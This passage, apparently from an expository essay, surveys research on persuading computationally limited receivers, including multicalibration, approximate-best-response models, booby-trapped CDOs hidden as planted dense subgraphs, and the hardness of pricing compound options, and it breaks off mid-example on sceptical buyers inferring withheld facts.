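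Perfect calibration is a demanding assumption, so it matters how quickly the caps loosen without it. In *Persuasive Calibration*, Feng and Tang (2025) let the sender's predictions be off by a small amount on average. They show that a sender who cares only about how the receiver acts on the prediction does best to exaggerate high predictions, understate low ones and leave those in the middle calibrated. With an average error of e, the derivation above gives caps of (q + e)/t for belief and (q + e)/t − q for false belief. If e is one percentage point, and q and t are as before, the cap on belief rises from 11.1 to 12.2 percent, but the cap on false belief doubles from 1.1 to 2.2 percent.

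### A thousand reports that look alike

The derivation assumed calibration on the messages this sender actually sends. A sender with more computing power than the receiver can make that assumption false.

Suppose there are 1,000 reports on 1,000 buildings, each listing several hundred accurate measurements. In 100 of the reports, the measurements together imply that the building is unsafe, but seeing this takes a long calculation. The receiver can't do the calculation, so all the reports look alike to it. It knows from experience that 90 percent of such buildings are sound, so it gives each one a 90 percent chance of being sound. This estimate is calibrated, and it is the best the receiver can make.

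A sender who can do the calculation now passes on only the 100 flawed reports. Every statement in them is true, and no measurement is missing, but the receiver says 90 percent each time and is wrong.

The share of true claims among the messages sent is zero, so the cap q/t is also zero, and a receiver calibrated on those messages would never have reached 90 percent. The receiver is calibrated on the whole pile, but the sender chose from it using a test the receiver can't run.

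An ideal receiver wouldn't need to know how the sender chose, because the content of each flawed report is enough to expose it. A receiver who can't do the calculation has to rely on inference from selection, and for that it must know or suspect that the sender selects. (A sender who built the flaws in doesn't have to do the calculation either, which is how the booby-trapped securities in the next section work.)

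If the receiver knows that this sender passes on only flawed reports, it gives every building a zero chance of being sound, and the trick stops working. More often it will know only that some senders do this. Suppose half of the reports it receives come from selective senders and half from honest ones who pass on whatever they have. Then 45 percent of the buildings are sound, and a calibrated receiver gives each one a 45 percent chance of being sound. The caps hold again, but the receiver underrates the honest senders' buildings, 90 percent of which are sound. If the receiver needs to be 80 percent sure before it buys, it buys from nobody once more than one report in nine comes from a selective sender.

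Outcomes can help the receiver if it learns them in time. Three unsafe buildings in a row would be a one-in-a-thousand event for an honest sender, so a receiver that quickly finds out which buildings were unsafe will soon be suspicious. It won't get this warning in time if the flaws take twenty years to show.

### Calibration against every efficient test

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) describes the same weakness in lending predictions. A lender could give everyone in a poor community the same low probability of repaying, equal to the community's average. These predictions would be calibrated for the community but would shut out the members who are likely to repay. Calibration for every possible subgroup would prevent this, but it would amount to predicting everyone perfectly, which no one can learn to do from a limited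 sample.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore choose a family C of groups that a limited test can identify from the available data, such as all the groups a small decision tree can identify. A predictor is multicalibrated if it is calibrated, up to a small error α, within every group in C. At the extreme, C contains every group that an efficient test can identify.

To apply this to persuasion, we can treat each message as an individual and the messages the sender chooses to send as a group. If C includes the sender's selection test, the receiver's beliefs are approximately calibrated on the selected messages. Both caps then apply, up to the calibration error, with q as the share of true claims among those messages. This holds even if the receiver doesn't know that the messages were selected. In the buildings example, a receiver who was multicalibrated against the long calculation couldn't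 have given all 1,000 buildings a 90 percent chance of being sound, since no building in the flawed group is sound.

How much computing power does this take? Hébert-Johnson and colleagues measure it by circuit size, roughly the number of elementary operations. If every test in C has size at most s, and every group makes up at least a share γ of the population, then a multicalibrated predictor exists whose size is at most proportional to

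s / (α⁴ × γ)

This holds however complicated the true probabilities are. A receiver can thus be safe against selection tests simpler than its own method of forming beliefs. The tests may have to be much simpler, since the formula gives 100,000 × s when α and γ are both 0.1. The guarantee may also not cover a sender who picks one message in a million, because the sender's group is too small.

Finding the predictor is harder than proving that it exists. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues start with a rough predictor, look for a group in C where it is miscalibrated, correct it on that group and repeat. The number of corrections stays small, but each search may have to go through all of C, which has about a quadrillion groups if each takes 50 bits to specify. They prove that finding the predictor is in general as hard as weak agnostic learning, which means finding a rule that does slightly better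 than chance whenever some rule in the family does clearly better. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, the time needed grows at least as some fixed power of the number of groups. So a receiver might have enough computing power to use a multicalibrated predictor but not to find one.

Even a listener with unlimited computing power could also miss some selection, because the tests in C use only the data in the message. A sender who has watched one of the buildings crack can use that knowledge to select data, and analyzing the measurements may not reveal it.

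Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, arrive at a closely related condition from cryptography. They imagine a medical board that audits a program for predicting whether patients will survive five years. The board receives patients' files with an outcome attached to each. Either these are the real outcomes, or a computer has drawn them at random using the program's probabilities. Write A for a test the board might run, which answers yes or no. The program's predictions are outcome indistinguishable if, for every test A in a given class,

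|P(A answers yes on real outcomes) − P(A answers yes on simulated outcomes)| ≤ ε

Suppose half of all patients are certain to survive and half are certain to die, but no efficient observer can tell the two groups apart. Dwork and colleagues point out that the best feasible understanding is then to predict a 1/2 chance of survival for everyone. This prediction is off by 1/2 for every patient, the largest error possible without favoring the wrong outcome, yet no efficient test of patients and outcomes can refute it.

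This is the strongest version of the claim that computing limits cause only ignorance, but it depends on drawing patients from the natural population, as the definition does. If someone who can tell the groups apart supplies only patients who will die, the program still outputs 1/2.

Dwork and colleagues vary how much the board may see. It may get only files and outcomes, get the program's prediction for each file as well, run the program on patients of its choice, or even read the code. They prove that indistinguishability for a board that sees the predictions is essentially equivalent to multicalibration, and that a predictor of size proportional to s/ε² can achieve it against tests of size s. If the board can also run the program k times on other patients, their construction has size s × k^O(1/ε²), with an exponent proportional to 1/ε², which is 100 at ε = 0.1. They show that, under plausible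 assumptions, no construction can keep the size polynomial in both s and 1/ε once the board can run the program or read its code.

A sender who can try out drafts on a copy of the receiver is like a board that can run the program. Protecting against this sender may therefore take far more computing power than protecting against one who sees only how the receiver reacts to messages actually sent.

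### Receivers who are nearly right

Economists and computer scientists have mostly studied a milder kind of limitation, in which the receiver comes close to the right answer. Chen and Lin (2023), in *Persuading a Behavioral Agent*, let the receiver choose any action whose expected payoff is within γ of the best. (This γ has nothing to do with the group size above.) They assume that every state has a single best action for the receiver, better than the others by at least Δ, and that every action is best in some state. If μ is the probability of the least likely state, the sender's best achievable payoff differs from its payoff against a perfect receiver by at most

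γ / (μ × Δ)

This is true whether the receiver's mistakes all help the sender or all hurt it.

In the prosecutor example, suppose the judge gets a payoff of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, and tolerates a loss of 0.01. The formula allows the 60 percent conviction rate to change by about 3.3 points, but the actual change is smaller. A judge who leans towards the prosecutor convicts once her belief in guilt reaches 0.495, which raises the maximum conviction rate to 60.6 percent. A judge who leans the other way may acquit unless her belief exceeds 0.505, and the prosecutor can then get just under 59.4 percent by incriminating slightly fewer innocent people.

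Chen and Lin's proof generalises that adjustment. With a small probability, the sender replaces its planned message with a recommendation of the action that is actually best for the receiver. This gives the receiver a clear reason to follow the recommendations and lowers the sender's payoff only slightly. Without the assumptions, the result can fail badly. If the receiver never strictly prefers the action the sender wants, a sender may earn nothing even if it would earn 1/2 against a perfect receiver who breaks ties in its favour.

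The theorem also covers receivers with slightly wrong beliefs. If the receiver's posterior is always within ε of the correct one, its choices are within 2ε of the best. But a receiver with limited computing power can have much larger errors. The receiver of the flawed building reports says 90 percent when the correct posterior is zero, and Dagum and Luby's result means that no fast method can keep the error below one half in general. The bound also weakens as the number of states grows. With 2⁵⁰ equally likely states, μ is about a quadrillionth, and the bound is useful only if γ is smaller still.

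Small errors do cause trouble for the sender. The prosecutor's test fails against a judge who is slightly stricter than he expected. Yang and Zhang (2024), in *Computational Aspects of Bayesian Persuasion under Approximate Best Response*, give a similar example in which a finely tuned policy for selling apples fails if the buyer puts the share of good apples at 32 percent instead of a third, or values a good apple at 0.98 instead of 1. Guarding against such a buyer is harder than persuading a perfect receiver. A sender who recommends a single action in each message, which is enough against a perfect receiver, can lose half of its achievable payoff. Yang and Zhang also prove that no polynomial-time method finds the best policy in general unless P equals NP, though a somewhat slower method finds a nearly optimal one.

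Another common model makes the receiver's mistakes random. In quantal response, a receiver with two options accepts with probability

1 / (1 + exp(β × (payoff from refusing − payoff from accepting)))

When β is zero, the receiver chooses between the two actions with equal probability, and as β grows it approaches a perfect receiver. A judge with β = 10 convicts only half the time when her belief that the defendant is guilty is 0.5, so the original test gets the prosecutor a conviction in about 30 percent of cases. He does better with a test that incriminates 26 percent of innocent defendants instead of 43 percent. A "guilty" report then raises the judge's belief to 0.62, and she convicts in about 44 percent of all cases.

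Feng, Ho and Tang (2023), in *Rationality-Robust Information Design*, show that this is part of a pattern. When the sender wants acceptance in every state, its best policy reveals less to a more rational receiver. The policy merges the favourable states into one message and reveals each unfavourable state exactly. A perfectly rational receiver refuses in the unfavourable states whether or not they are merged, so merging them makes no difference to the sender. A noisy receiver sometimes accepts by mistake, and on average does so more often when it knows exactly how bad each offer is.

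The best policy of this kind for a perfect receiver also gives the sender at least half of what it could have got by knowing β. If the sender's payoff also depends on the state, no policy guarantees any fixed fraction of that amount. The q/t cap still applies to this receiver's beliefs but no longer to its actions, since a judge who decides by tossing a coin, for example, convicts half of all defendants without any evidence.

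Some shortcuts produce sizable, systematic errors. A receiver can make inference much easier by treating related quantities as independent, which removes arrows from the network. Senkov and Kerman (2025), in *Persuasion with simplistic worldviews*, give the example of a company that wants to build a profitable factory and a consultant who wants it to be sustainable. The factory is profitable with probability 0.3, sustainable with probability 0.35, and both with probability 0.15. A company that ignores the connection estimates the probability of both by multiplying 0.3 by 0.35, which gives 0.105.

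To persuade this company to build, the consultant has to make her recommendation more informative about profit. The company then makes the right decision 75.8 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent if it had understood the connection. The consultant gets her way 89.2 percent of the time instead of 95. With other numbers, the shortcut hurts the company and helps the consultant. Senkov and Kerman prove that the shortcut helps the receiver exactly when it makes the states in which the two sides agree seem less likely than they are. A sender who knows about the shortcut can therefore do better or worse than against a perfect receiver, and the receiver can't tell which without working out the connection it ignored.

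### Receivers who learn the policy from experience

The behavioural models so far assume that the receiver knows the sender's policy. *Designing Inferable Signaling Schemes for Bayesian Persuasion* (Probine, Karabag and Topcu, 2025) removes that assumption. The sender keeps to one policy, and the receiver learns the true state after each round. The receiver counts how often each state has followed each message and uses these frequencies as its posterior.

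Exactly half of the people the prosecutor's ideal test reports as guilty are guilty. However long the judge's records go back, chance will put the recorded share below one half nearly half the time, and she will then acquit. The prosecutor therefore wins convictions in little more than 30 percent of cases. If he instead chooses a test that is right about 60 percent of those it incriminates, and the judge has seen 100 such reports, her records will support conviction about 98 percent of the time. He then wins convictions in about 49 percent of cases.

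Probine and colleagues prove a general bound on what the sender loses. After about k rounds, on a payoff scale from 0 to 1, the loss is at most

sum over messages of √(P(message)/k) × (spread of the posterior) / (distance to the nearest switch)

The spread is zero when a message reveals the state and large when it leaves much uncertainty. The last term is the distance from the posterior to a belief at which the receiver would change its action. This distance is zero for the prosecutor's ideal test, so the bound gives no guarantee. The sender gains by using fewer, more informative messages and keeping posteriors away from the receiver's thresholds. Policies that Probine and colleagues computed for a safety-alert system had fewer messages and led to more clearly distinct actions than the policy that would be best if people already knew it.

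This is good news for the receiver, but learning can take very long. Probine and colleagues construct a family of problems with n states in which a nearly ideal policy takes at least on the order of n⁴ rounds to bring the sender within about 1/n of the ideal payoff. Fifty states would mean millions of rounds, up to a constant factor, and a product described by 50 yes-or-no facts has far more than fifty states. The model also assumes that the truth comes out every time, so a receiver who never learns which buildings were unsafe would have nothing to count.

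A sender who changes its policy over time can exploit the receiver's memory. Lin and Chen (2024), in *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent*, consider receivers who, for each message, favour the action with the best total payoff so far. In their example, two states, A and B, are equally likely, and the sender can earn at most zero against a perfect receiver. For the first half of the game, the sender uses message 1 in state A and message 2 in state B, and the receiver learns what the messages mean, but then the sender swaps the messages.

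Message 1 now means B, but the action suited to B lost heavily after that message in the first half. The receiver therefore avoids it and soon settles on a cautious third action, which the sender wants in state B. Lin and Chen calculate that the sender averages about 1/2 per round.

Lin and Chen also show that receivers with no swap regret are safe from this. A receiver has no swap regret if, looking back, it could not have earned noticeably more per round by replacing one action with another every time it took that action after a given message. Under mild conditions, the sender's average payoff against such a receiver can exceed the ideal maximum by at most an amount proportional to the receiver's average regret, which shrinks as the game goes on. This holds even if the sender knows the receiver's learning method and changes its policy every round. The receiver can achieve no swap regret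 with simple methods that require neither a prior nor knowledge of the sender's policy.

The guarantee covers the average over the whole game, so a sender can still choose when the errors happen. Suppose a buyer gains 1 from a sound building and loses 9 from an unsafe one, so it should buy only when it is at least 90 percent sure the building is sound. A sender passes on the reports for 900 sound buildings first and those for 100 unsafe ones last. The share of sound buildings on the sender's record never falls below 90 percent, so a buyer that relies on that record buys all 1,000. The buyer is wrong about each of the last 100, but it breaks even and has no regret, because refusing every building would also have earned it nothing.

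## Can a seller who publishes everything still hide something?

A seller could turn the factoring puzzle into a security. Arora, Barak and colleagues (2012), in *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products*, describe a contract that contains a 1,000-digit number. The contract pays out if next January's unemployment rate, rounded to a whole number, is the last digit of one of the number's factors. A seller who made the number by multiplying two primes knows its factors and can price the contract from an unemployment forecast. Buyers can read the whole contract, but even a sophisticated bank would have no idea what to pay for it.

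Nobody trades contracts like this. But Arora and colleagues argue that a seller can get the same effect with the kind of security that banks built from mortgages before the 2008 crash, even if buyers can see what is in every security on offer.

### Pools, tranches and lemons

A lemon is a worthless product that looks like a good one. In 1970 George Akerlof used second-hand cars to show how lemons can ruin a market. Suppose a working car is worth $1,000 to a buyer and 20 percent of cars are lemons worth nothing. A buyer who can't tell them apart pays at most $800. Owners know what they have, so an owner who wants more than $800 for a good car leaves the market, and the cars that remain are worse on average. Owners may value their cars less than buyers do, perhaps because they are moving abroad. All the good cars sell only if that gap is at least $200, which is the lemon cost.

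Banks can reduce the lemon cost of mortgages by pooling them and selling the safest part of the pool. Say a bank holds 100 mortgages, each of which pays $1 million or defaults and pays nothing, independently of the others. The bank sells the right to the first $80 million that comes in, called the senior tranche, and keeps the rest. Such securities are called collateralized debt obligations, or CDOs. Suppose buyers think the default rate is 10 percent, and only the bank knows it is 15. The mortgages are then worth $5 million less than buyers think, but the senior tranche is worth only about $150,000 less, because it loses money only if more than 20 mortgages default, which is still unusual. Peter DeMarzo proved in 2005 that a tranche of this kind is the seller's best response to the lemons problem in a fairly general model, and that the lemon cost per asset disappears as the number of assets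 grows.

DeMarzo's seller puts all its assets into one CDO. A large bank has too many mortgages for that, so it sells many CDOs and has to decide which mortgages go into each.

### How to rig a public portfolio

In the model of Arora and colleagues, mortgages are divided into N classes, for example by region and credit score, with C mortgages in each. A mortgage in a good class defaults with probability 1/2, which is unrealistically high but keeps the algebra simple. Every mortgage in a lemon class defaults. Buyers know that the number of lemon classes is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 2n, but only the bank knows which classes are lemons.

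The bank divides the mortgages into M pools of D mortgages, taking each mortgage in a pool from a different class. Each pool backs a binary CDO, which pays a fixed sum unless more than (D + b)/2 of its mortgages default, in which case it pays nothing. The number b sets the safety margin. Every buyer can see which classes are in which pools.

A pool of 2,500 mortgages without lemons has 1,250 defaults on average, with a standard deviation of 25. If b is 150, the CDO fails when there are more than 1,325 defaults, which happens about once in 800 times. Now suppose the bank has 300 lemons to place in ten pools of this size. If it puts 30 in each, each CDO fails about once in 130 times, so on average 0.07 of the ten fail. If it puts all 300 in one pool, that pool has 1,400 defaults on average, and its CDO is almost certain to fail. The mortgages are the same in both cases, but the buyers' expected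 loss is more than ten times as large in the second.

The number of lemons needed to sink a pool of size D is a small multiple of √D, which is 12 percent of a pool of 2,500 but only 0.6 percent of a pool of a million. Similarly, if everyone else in an election votes at random, a bloc of voters about as large as the square root of the electorate has a good chance of deciding the result.

The bank keeps whatever the mortgages pay beyond what the CDOs owe. A failed CDO owes nothing, even though many of its mortgages are still paying, so the bank profits when a CDO fails. Its best plan is therefore to choose m of the pools and put d lemons in each, where d is a small multiple of √D. Arora and colleagues call these pools a booby trap.

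### What the buyer has to find

A buyer can look for a trap by drawing a dot for each class and each pool, and a line between a class and a pool whenever the pool contains a mortgage from that class. The trap is a dense subgraph, meaning a group of classes and a group of pools with many more lines between them than chance would produce.

A buyer with unlimited computing power can look for tampering without knowing which classes are lemons. For every group of 2n classes, he can check whether any group of m pools contains too many of them. Arora and colleagues prove that a random assignment almost never produces a group that dense. The chance for any particular choice of classes and pools is so small that it remains small after multiplying by the number of possible choices. A buyer who finds a dense group can therefore be nearly certain that the bank tampered, and probably also learns which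 classes are the lemons. This is inference from selection, because he learns about the classes from where the bank put them.

With 1,000 classes, there are about 10⁸⁵ ways to choose 50 of them, so no real buyer can search this way. Faster methods include counting the classes that each pair of pools has in common and counting the closed loops of four lines in the drawing. A more powerful optimisation technique, semidefinite programming, gives an upper limit on how dense any group could be. All of these methods can find a trap that is big or dense enough, so the bank has to keep the trap too small and sparse for any of them to detect.

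Telling a random drawing from one with a hidden dense group is the planted dense subgraph problem. In the honest version, every pool takes its D classes at random. In the rigged version, m of the pools take d of their classes from a hidden group of 2n classes and the rest at random, with small adjustments so that no class appears suspiciously often overall. Arora and colleagues assume that no polynomial-time method can tell the two versions apart noticeably better than by guessing, provided that for some δ above zero

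- MD is much larger than N;
- (md²/n)² is much smaller than MD²/N;
- n is at least about N^(0.5+δ), and m at least about M^(0.5+δ);
- d is about √D, give or take logarithmic factors.

The second condition is what makes loop counting and semidefinite programming fail. If the assumption is right, honest and rigged portfolios are computationally indistinguishable.

### The lemon cost of complexity

Arora and colleagues measure the damage by extending Akerlof's lemon cost to a whole portfolio:

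lemon cost = expected payout with no lemons − expected payout with 2n lemon classes, placed as badly as possible for the buyer

A buyer who can detect traps only has to consider placements without one. Other buyers also have to allow for traps they would miss. If the bank sold its mortgages directly, the lemon cost would be n, because each of the 2n lemon classes would have paid 1/2 on average if it were not a lemon.

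The main theorem for binary CDOs applies when N is much larger than M but much smaller than M√D. The bank can then hide a trap of roughly n√(M/N) CDOs. Each CDO owes about N/(2M), so if all the CDOs in the trap fail, buyers lose about n√(N/M)/2. This is more than n, so buyers who can't detect traps would be better off without the CDOs. For buyers who can detect traps, the lemon cost is only about n × N/(M√D), which is less than n.

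The table below compares this result with those for other products, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. The examples in brackets assume ten times as many classes as pools and 10,000 mortgages per pool.

| Product | Lemon cost if the buyer can detect traps | Lemon cost if the buyer can't |
|---|---|---|
| Mortgages sold directly | n | n |
| Binary CDOs | n × N/(M√D) (0.1n) | n × √(N/M) (3.2n) |
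| Tranched CDOs | n × N/(MD) (0.001n) | n × √(N/(MD)) (0.03n) |
| Binary CDO made of binary CDOs | almost 0 | N/4, the entire payout |

An ordinary, tranched CDO loses a little more with each default beyond the threshold instead of failing all at once. One default can never cost the buyer more than one mortgage's payment, so pooling still protects buyers who can't detect a trap, though less well than it protects those who can. Arora and colleagues add that real tranched products may behave more like binary ones than they appear to, because even a small loss can lead to a rating downgrade and lawsuits.

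### Buyers who trust and buyers who don't

The outcome depends on what the buyer believes about the seller. A buyer who assumes that the bank filled the pools at random pays too much, because his estimates would be calibrated for randomly filled portfolios and this one wasn't filled that way. He is like the receiver of the flawed building reports, except that here the seller created the flaw and left it in plain view.

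A buyer who knows about booby traps assumes there is one and offers less. He isn't misled on average, but a seller who has few lemons and planted no trap can't get a fair price. *Complex Financial Products*, a commentary published with a shorter version of the paper, describes the same dilemma, in which either sellers make excess profits by fooling buyers or buyers learn not to trust them.

Arora and colleagues work out the second case using DeMarzo's model. The seller needs cash and values a dollar's worth of mortgages at 90 cents. It shows confidence in its portfolio by keeping part of it, which is costly, and buyers pay more per share the more it keeps. If a tenth of the classes are lemons, a seller that offers the mortgages directly loses 6.2 percent of what they would be worth without lemons, compared with a market in which buyers know everything. With binary CDOs, the loss is 2.3 percent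 if buyers can rule out a trap and 8.5 percent if they can't, which is close to the 9 percent the seller would lose by selling nothing.

By DeMarzo's formula, the seller in these examples sells about 31 percent of the mortgages if it offers them directly. It sells about 88 percent of the CDOs if buyers can check them, and less than 6 percent if they can't.

### Why an honest seller can't just prove it

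In the unraveling argument, a seller with a good car shows a certificate. The bank has nothing similar to show. Proving that a portfolio contains a trap is easy, because one can list the classes and pools involved and let anyone count the lines. Proving that it contains none means ruling out every possible group, and nobody knows a short proof of that. In a reply to readers of CITP's *Intractability of Financial Derivatives*, a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, Boaz Barak added that in the worst case, for some parameters, such proofs don't exist unless NP equals coNP. (The class coNP contains the questions for which a "no" answer has a quickly checkable proof. Most researchers believe that it differs from NP.)

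The bank could promise to pay a large fine if anyone finds a dense subgraph. But Arora and colleagues point out that real portfolios have to satisfy many constraints, so an honest bank may not know whether a dense subgraph has arisen by accident. A buyer who found one by luck or a long search could then collect the fine from a bank that had done nothing wrong.

Waiting for the mortgages to default may not settle the matter either. Lemons that always default are obvious afterwards, but suppose that default rates range evenly from 20 to 80 percent in good classes and from 50 to 80 percent in lemon classes. Half of the good classes then look just like lemons even after all the results are in. Arora and colleagues prove, for a somewhat different model of how the bank builds the pools, that a trap that is hard to find before the defaults is also hard to find afterwards. Buyers in that model can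 see from the number of lines per pool that someone has added something but can't find out where.

Another approach is to vouch for how the pools were filled. The bank could use random numbers from a trusted public authority or, as one reader of the blog post suggested, generate them together with the buyer. *Certifiably Pseudorandom Financial Derivatives* (Zuckerman, 2019) considers a bank that instead derives its random numbers from the current time with a cryptographic function. This bank could still manipulate the outcome by trying many different times and many ways of numbering its assets, then using whichever result suited it best.

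### A layout that leaves little to gain

Zuckerman's own solution is for a regulator, or a seller who wants to attract buyers, to choose in advance a particular graph with no dense subgraph. The seller can still decide which asset goes on which dot, and buyers only have to check that the seller used the right graph. Mathematicians know how to build some graphs that provably have no dense subgraph, even though it may be hard to tell whether an arbitrary graph has one.

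The graphs he uses are called expanders. In an expander, any small group of assets is spread over almost as many pools as it could reach. Suppose each asset goes into 100 pools. (This is common for assets such as credit default swaps, which insure against default. With mortgages, one can treat a whole class as a single asset.) Ten lemons then fill 1,000 places. If any ten assets reach at least 950 different pools, at most 50 of those places can be repeats, so at least 900 pools contain exactly one lemon. This is true whichever ten dots the seller chooses for the lemons, so the seller can do little to concentrate them, and the CDOs pay out nearly the same amount wherever the lemons are.

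In general, moving the lemons around can't change the total payout of a tranche by more than

number of lemons × number of pools per asset × value lost when a lemon replaces a good asset

With an expander, the number of pools per asset in this formula can be replaced by a smaller number, the largest average shortfall per lemon in pools that contain exactly one lemon. In the example, this replaces 100 with 10, which lowers the limit on a dishonest seller's gain by 90 percent. Zuckerman proves this for any tranche and doesn't need the assets to be independent. They can all depend on the state of the economy, for instance, as long as they are independent once that state is known. Buyers still bear the cost of lemons that an honest seller has placed at random.

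The guarantee is weak at practical sizes. Zuckerman gives a formula for explicitly constructed expanders. With a trillion assets, a trillion pools and 10,000 pools per asset, one setting of this formula covers 17 lemons and only halves the seller's possible gain. Most random graphs are much better expanders than these, but it seems hard to certify that any particular graph is one of them, which was the buyer's original problem. Zuckerman also leaves open how to treat CDOs made of other CDOs, where the table shows the largest losses.

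More generally, this suggests that a rule about the form of a truthful speaker's disclosure can protect a listener with limited computing power when disclosing more facts would not. The bank had already disclosed everything about its pools except which classes were bad.

### Is the problem really that hard?

Keith Irwin, another reader of CITP's post, objected that Arora and colleagues never calculated how long it would take to check actual CDOs. Many problems that are intractable in general are manageable at the sizes found in practice. Irwin also suggested that buyers might do well enough with an approximate price.

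The second objection fails if the assumption holds, because any efficient estimate would then be nearly the same for an honest portfolio and a rigged one, although their values are far apart. The first is harder to dismiss. Barak conceded that the team had not thoroughly studied derivatives on the market, but he expected real-world complications to make the buyer's task harder. Arora and colleagues write that most of the effects in their formulas are already significant when the quantities are in the thousands. This is too optimistic for one of their illustrations, which uses pools of D = N^0.3 mortgages and puts 6√D lemons in each trapped pool. A pool has room for that many lemons only if there are more than 150,000 asset classes.

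The assumption is stronger than P ≠ NP. The blog post calls the buyer's problem NP-complete, which concerns only the worst cases, but the bank needs nearly every graph of the kind it produces to be hard. Proofs of NP-hardness also don't cover approximate answers. *Sherali-Adams Integrality Gaps Matching the Log-Density Threshold* (2018) notes that nobody had shown that it is NP-hard to find the densest group of a given size to within 1 percent. Researchers have instead tried to prove that particular families of algorithms fail.

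Much of this work uses a rule of thumb about log-density, which is the logarithm of the average number of lines per dot divided by the logarithm of the number of dots. A graph with 10,000 dots and an average of 100 lines per dot has a log-density of 0.5, and so does a hidden group of 100 dots that each have ten lines to others in the group. According to the rule, which *Sum-of-Squares Lower Bounds for Densest $k$-Subgraph* (2023) explains, efficient methods can detect a hidden group if its log-density is higher than the whole graph's and can't if it is lower. Other methods do better when the number of dots in the group is larger than the square root of the number in the whole graph. Arora and colleagues kept their traps below the log-density threshold as a precaution, although the algorithm behind it doesn't directly apply to graphs of classes and pools.

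Nobody appears to have overturned the assumption since. *Detecting Arbitrary Planted Subgraphs in Random Graphs* (2025) finds that some hidden groups above a certain density could be detected with unlimited computation but not by any polynomial-time method, if another unproven conjecture, about tests based on simple polynomials, is true. *Recovery of Planted Subgraphs* (2026) reports that many other hardness results start from the planted clique problem, in which every dot in the hidden group has a line to every other. *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted $\Theta(\sqrt{n})$-cliques* (2026) presents better methods for cliques about as large as the square root of the number of dots in the graph, and still treats clearly smaller ones as hard to detect. *Constant-Factor Local Approximation for Bipartite Densest Subgraph* (October 2026) still uses a planted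 clique assumption to derive limits on searching graphs with two kinds of dots, like those of classes and pools. The bank's trap is larger than these cliques but far sparser, so evidence about cliques applies to it only indirectly.

A buyer only needs to learn that there is a trap, not where it is. *Algorithmic Contiguity from Low-Degree Heuristic II* (2026) studies hidden groups larger than the square root of the number of vertices in the graph, which can be easier to detect than to locate. The bank therefore has to make detection hard too, so it evens out how often each class appears.

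Trusted assumptions sometimes fail. In October 2026, Anthropic's algorithm refuted the belief that 3-SAT takes exponential time. OpenAI announced its own refutation that month, and Szeider points out that if it holds, every lower bound derived from that belief rests on a false premise. The planted dense subgraph assumption is separate, but it is also unproven. Arora and colleagues expect that a better algorithm would correspondingly shrink the booby traps a bank can hide, so it wouldn't necessarily eliminate them.

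It is also unclear whether any bank has done this. The magazine version of *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* describes Abacus, a product sold by Goldman Sachs. The US Securities and Exchange Commission alleged that the bank had let an investor who was betting against the mortgages help choose them. Two banks that didn't know this lost almost $1 billion within months. Zuckerman writes that sellers appear to have packed lemons into CDOs before the 2008 crisis. But these sellers didn't need a hard computational problem to hide them, since buyers couldn't see the whole market and rating agencies relied on simple simulations. Testing the theory on past data would also be difficult, because there is no public record of everything a bank sold.

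### Options on options

The bank's trick depends on keeping secret which classes are lemons. In *The computational hardness of pricing compound options*, Braverman and Pasricha study a model without that secret. Both traders have the same complete description of how the world might develop, and nobody has tampered with anything, but the security can still be impractical to price.

A call option is the right to buy something at a fixed price on a fixed date, and a compound option is an option on another option. To see how compound options become hard to price, imagine 50 coin flips, one a day, and a basic security that pays $1 at the end if the results satisfy a published formula. The first layer is two options, each to buy this security for 50 cents just before the last flip. If the formula will be satisfied whichever way the coin lands, the security is worth $1 and each option is worth 50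 cents, so the pair is worth $1. If only one result would satisfy it, the security is worth 50 cents and the options are worth nothing. The second layer is two options, exercisable a day earlier, each to buy the whole first layer for 50 cents, and later layers follow the same pattern.

After 50 layers, the final option is worth $1 if every sequence of flips satisfies the formula, and nothing if even one doesn't. An event with probability one in a quadrillion therefore determines the whole price. Checking whether a formula is always true is as hard as solving 3-SAT, so pricing the option is NP-hard. If the layers are options to sell, pricing becomes PSPACE-hard. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and it includes all of NP.

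A seller could also plant the exception by using a one-way function to disguise a single failing sequence in the formula. It would then know, without any difficult computation, that the option was worthless. The buyer would have the complete contract and still think the formula might always hold.

Real securities don't have 50 layers, so Braverman and Pasricha also consider three or four. They assume that traders estimate prices by running simulations, and that pricing each layer requires knowing the value of the one below to within 0.001. Each additional layer then multiplies the number of simulations by about a million. Three layers take about 10¹⁸ simulations and four take about 10²⁴. At a billion simulations per second, a trader would need about 32 years to price the three-layer option. A competitor with a thousand times the computing power would need 12 days, and could then buy the option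 when it was underpriced and sell it when it was overpriced. Braverman and Pasricha suggest that this may be one reason financial firms spend so much on computers.

Pricing is difficult partly because each layer magnifies small differences in the one below. Braverman and Pasricha also tried a version in which every layer's true value is exactly 0 or 1, which leaves no small differences to magnify. The number of simulations fell slightly but still grew exponentially with the number of layers. They leave open whether pricing would become easy if a rule capped how much a security could gain or lose.

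## Can a limited listener work out what was left out?

A bank that publishes the contents of every pool leaves buyers with a hard calculation, but most speakers do something simpler and leave facts out. *A study in the pragmatics of persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2006) gives the example of an election with ten voters. Someone who knows how all ten will vote mentions that three of them support candidate A. What the listener should infer depends on how the speaker chose those three. A friend would probably have picked typical voters, so A looks likely to win. A campaigner for A would have named three supporters however the other seven planned to vote, so the same statement would be weak evidence.

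### Assuming the worst

A listener can treat missing facts as Grossman's apple buyers do, by assuming the worst state consistent with what the speaker disclosed. Let S be the set of states that fit both the disclosed facts and everything the buyer already knew, and let V(s) be what the product is worth to the buyer in state s. A sceptical buyer then pays

min over s in S of V(s)

If the seller says only true things, the true state is always in S, so this buyer never pays more than the product is worth. The guarantee doesn't depend on the seller's motives or computing power.

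The rule is easy to apply when each attribute only helps or only hurts, and every combination of attributes is possible. If a car has 50 yes-or-no attributes and the seller discloses 30, the buyer sets each of the other 20 to its worse value. That takes 20 steps, although about a million combinations remain possible.

It gets harder when known constraints link the attributes. Suppose a car is worth $10,000, or $4,000 if it has been through a flood, and buyers know three things about flooded cars of this model:

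- They have rust or a new carpet.
- If they have rust, they have new wiring.
- If they have a new carpet, they have new wiring.

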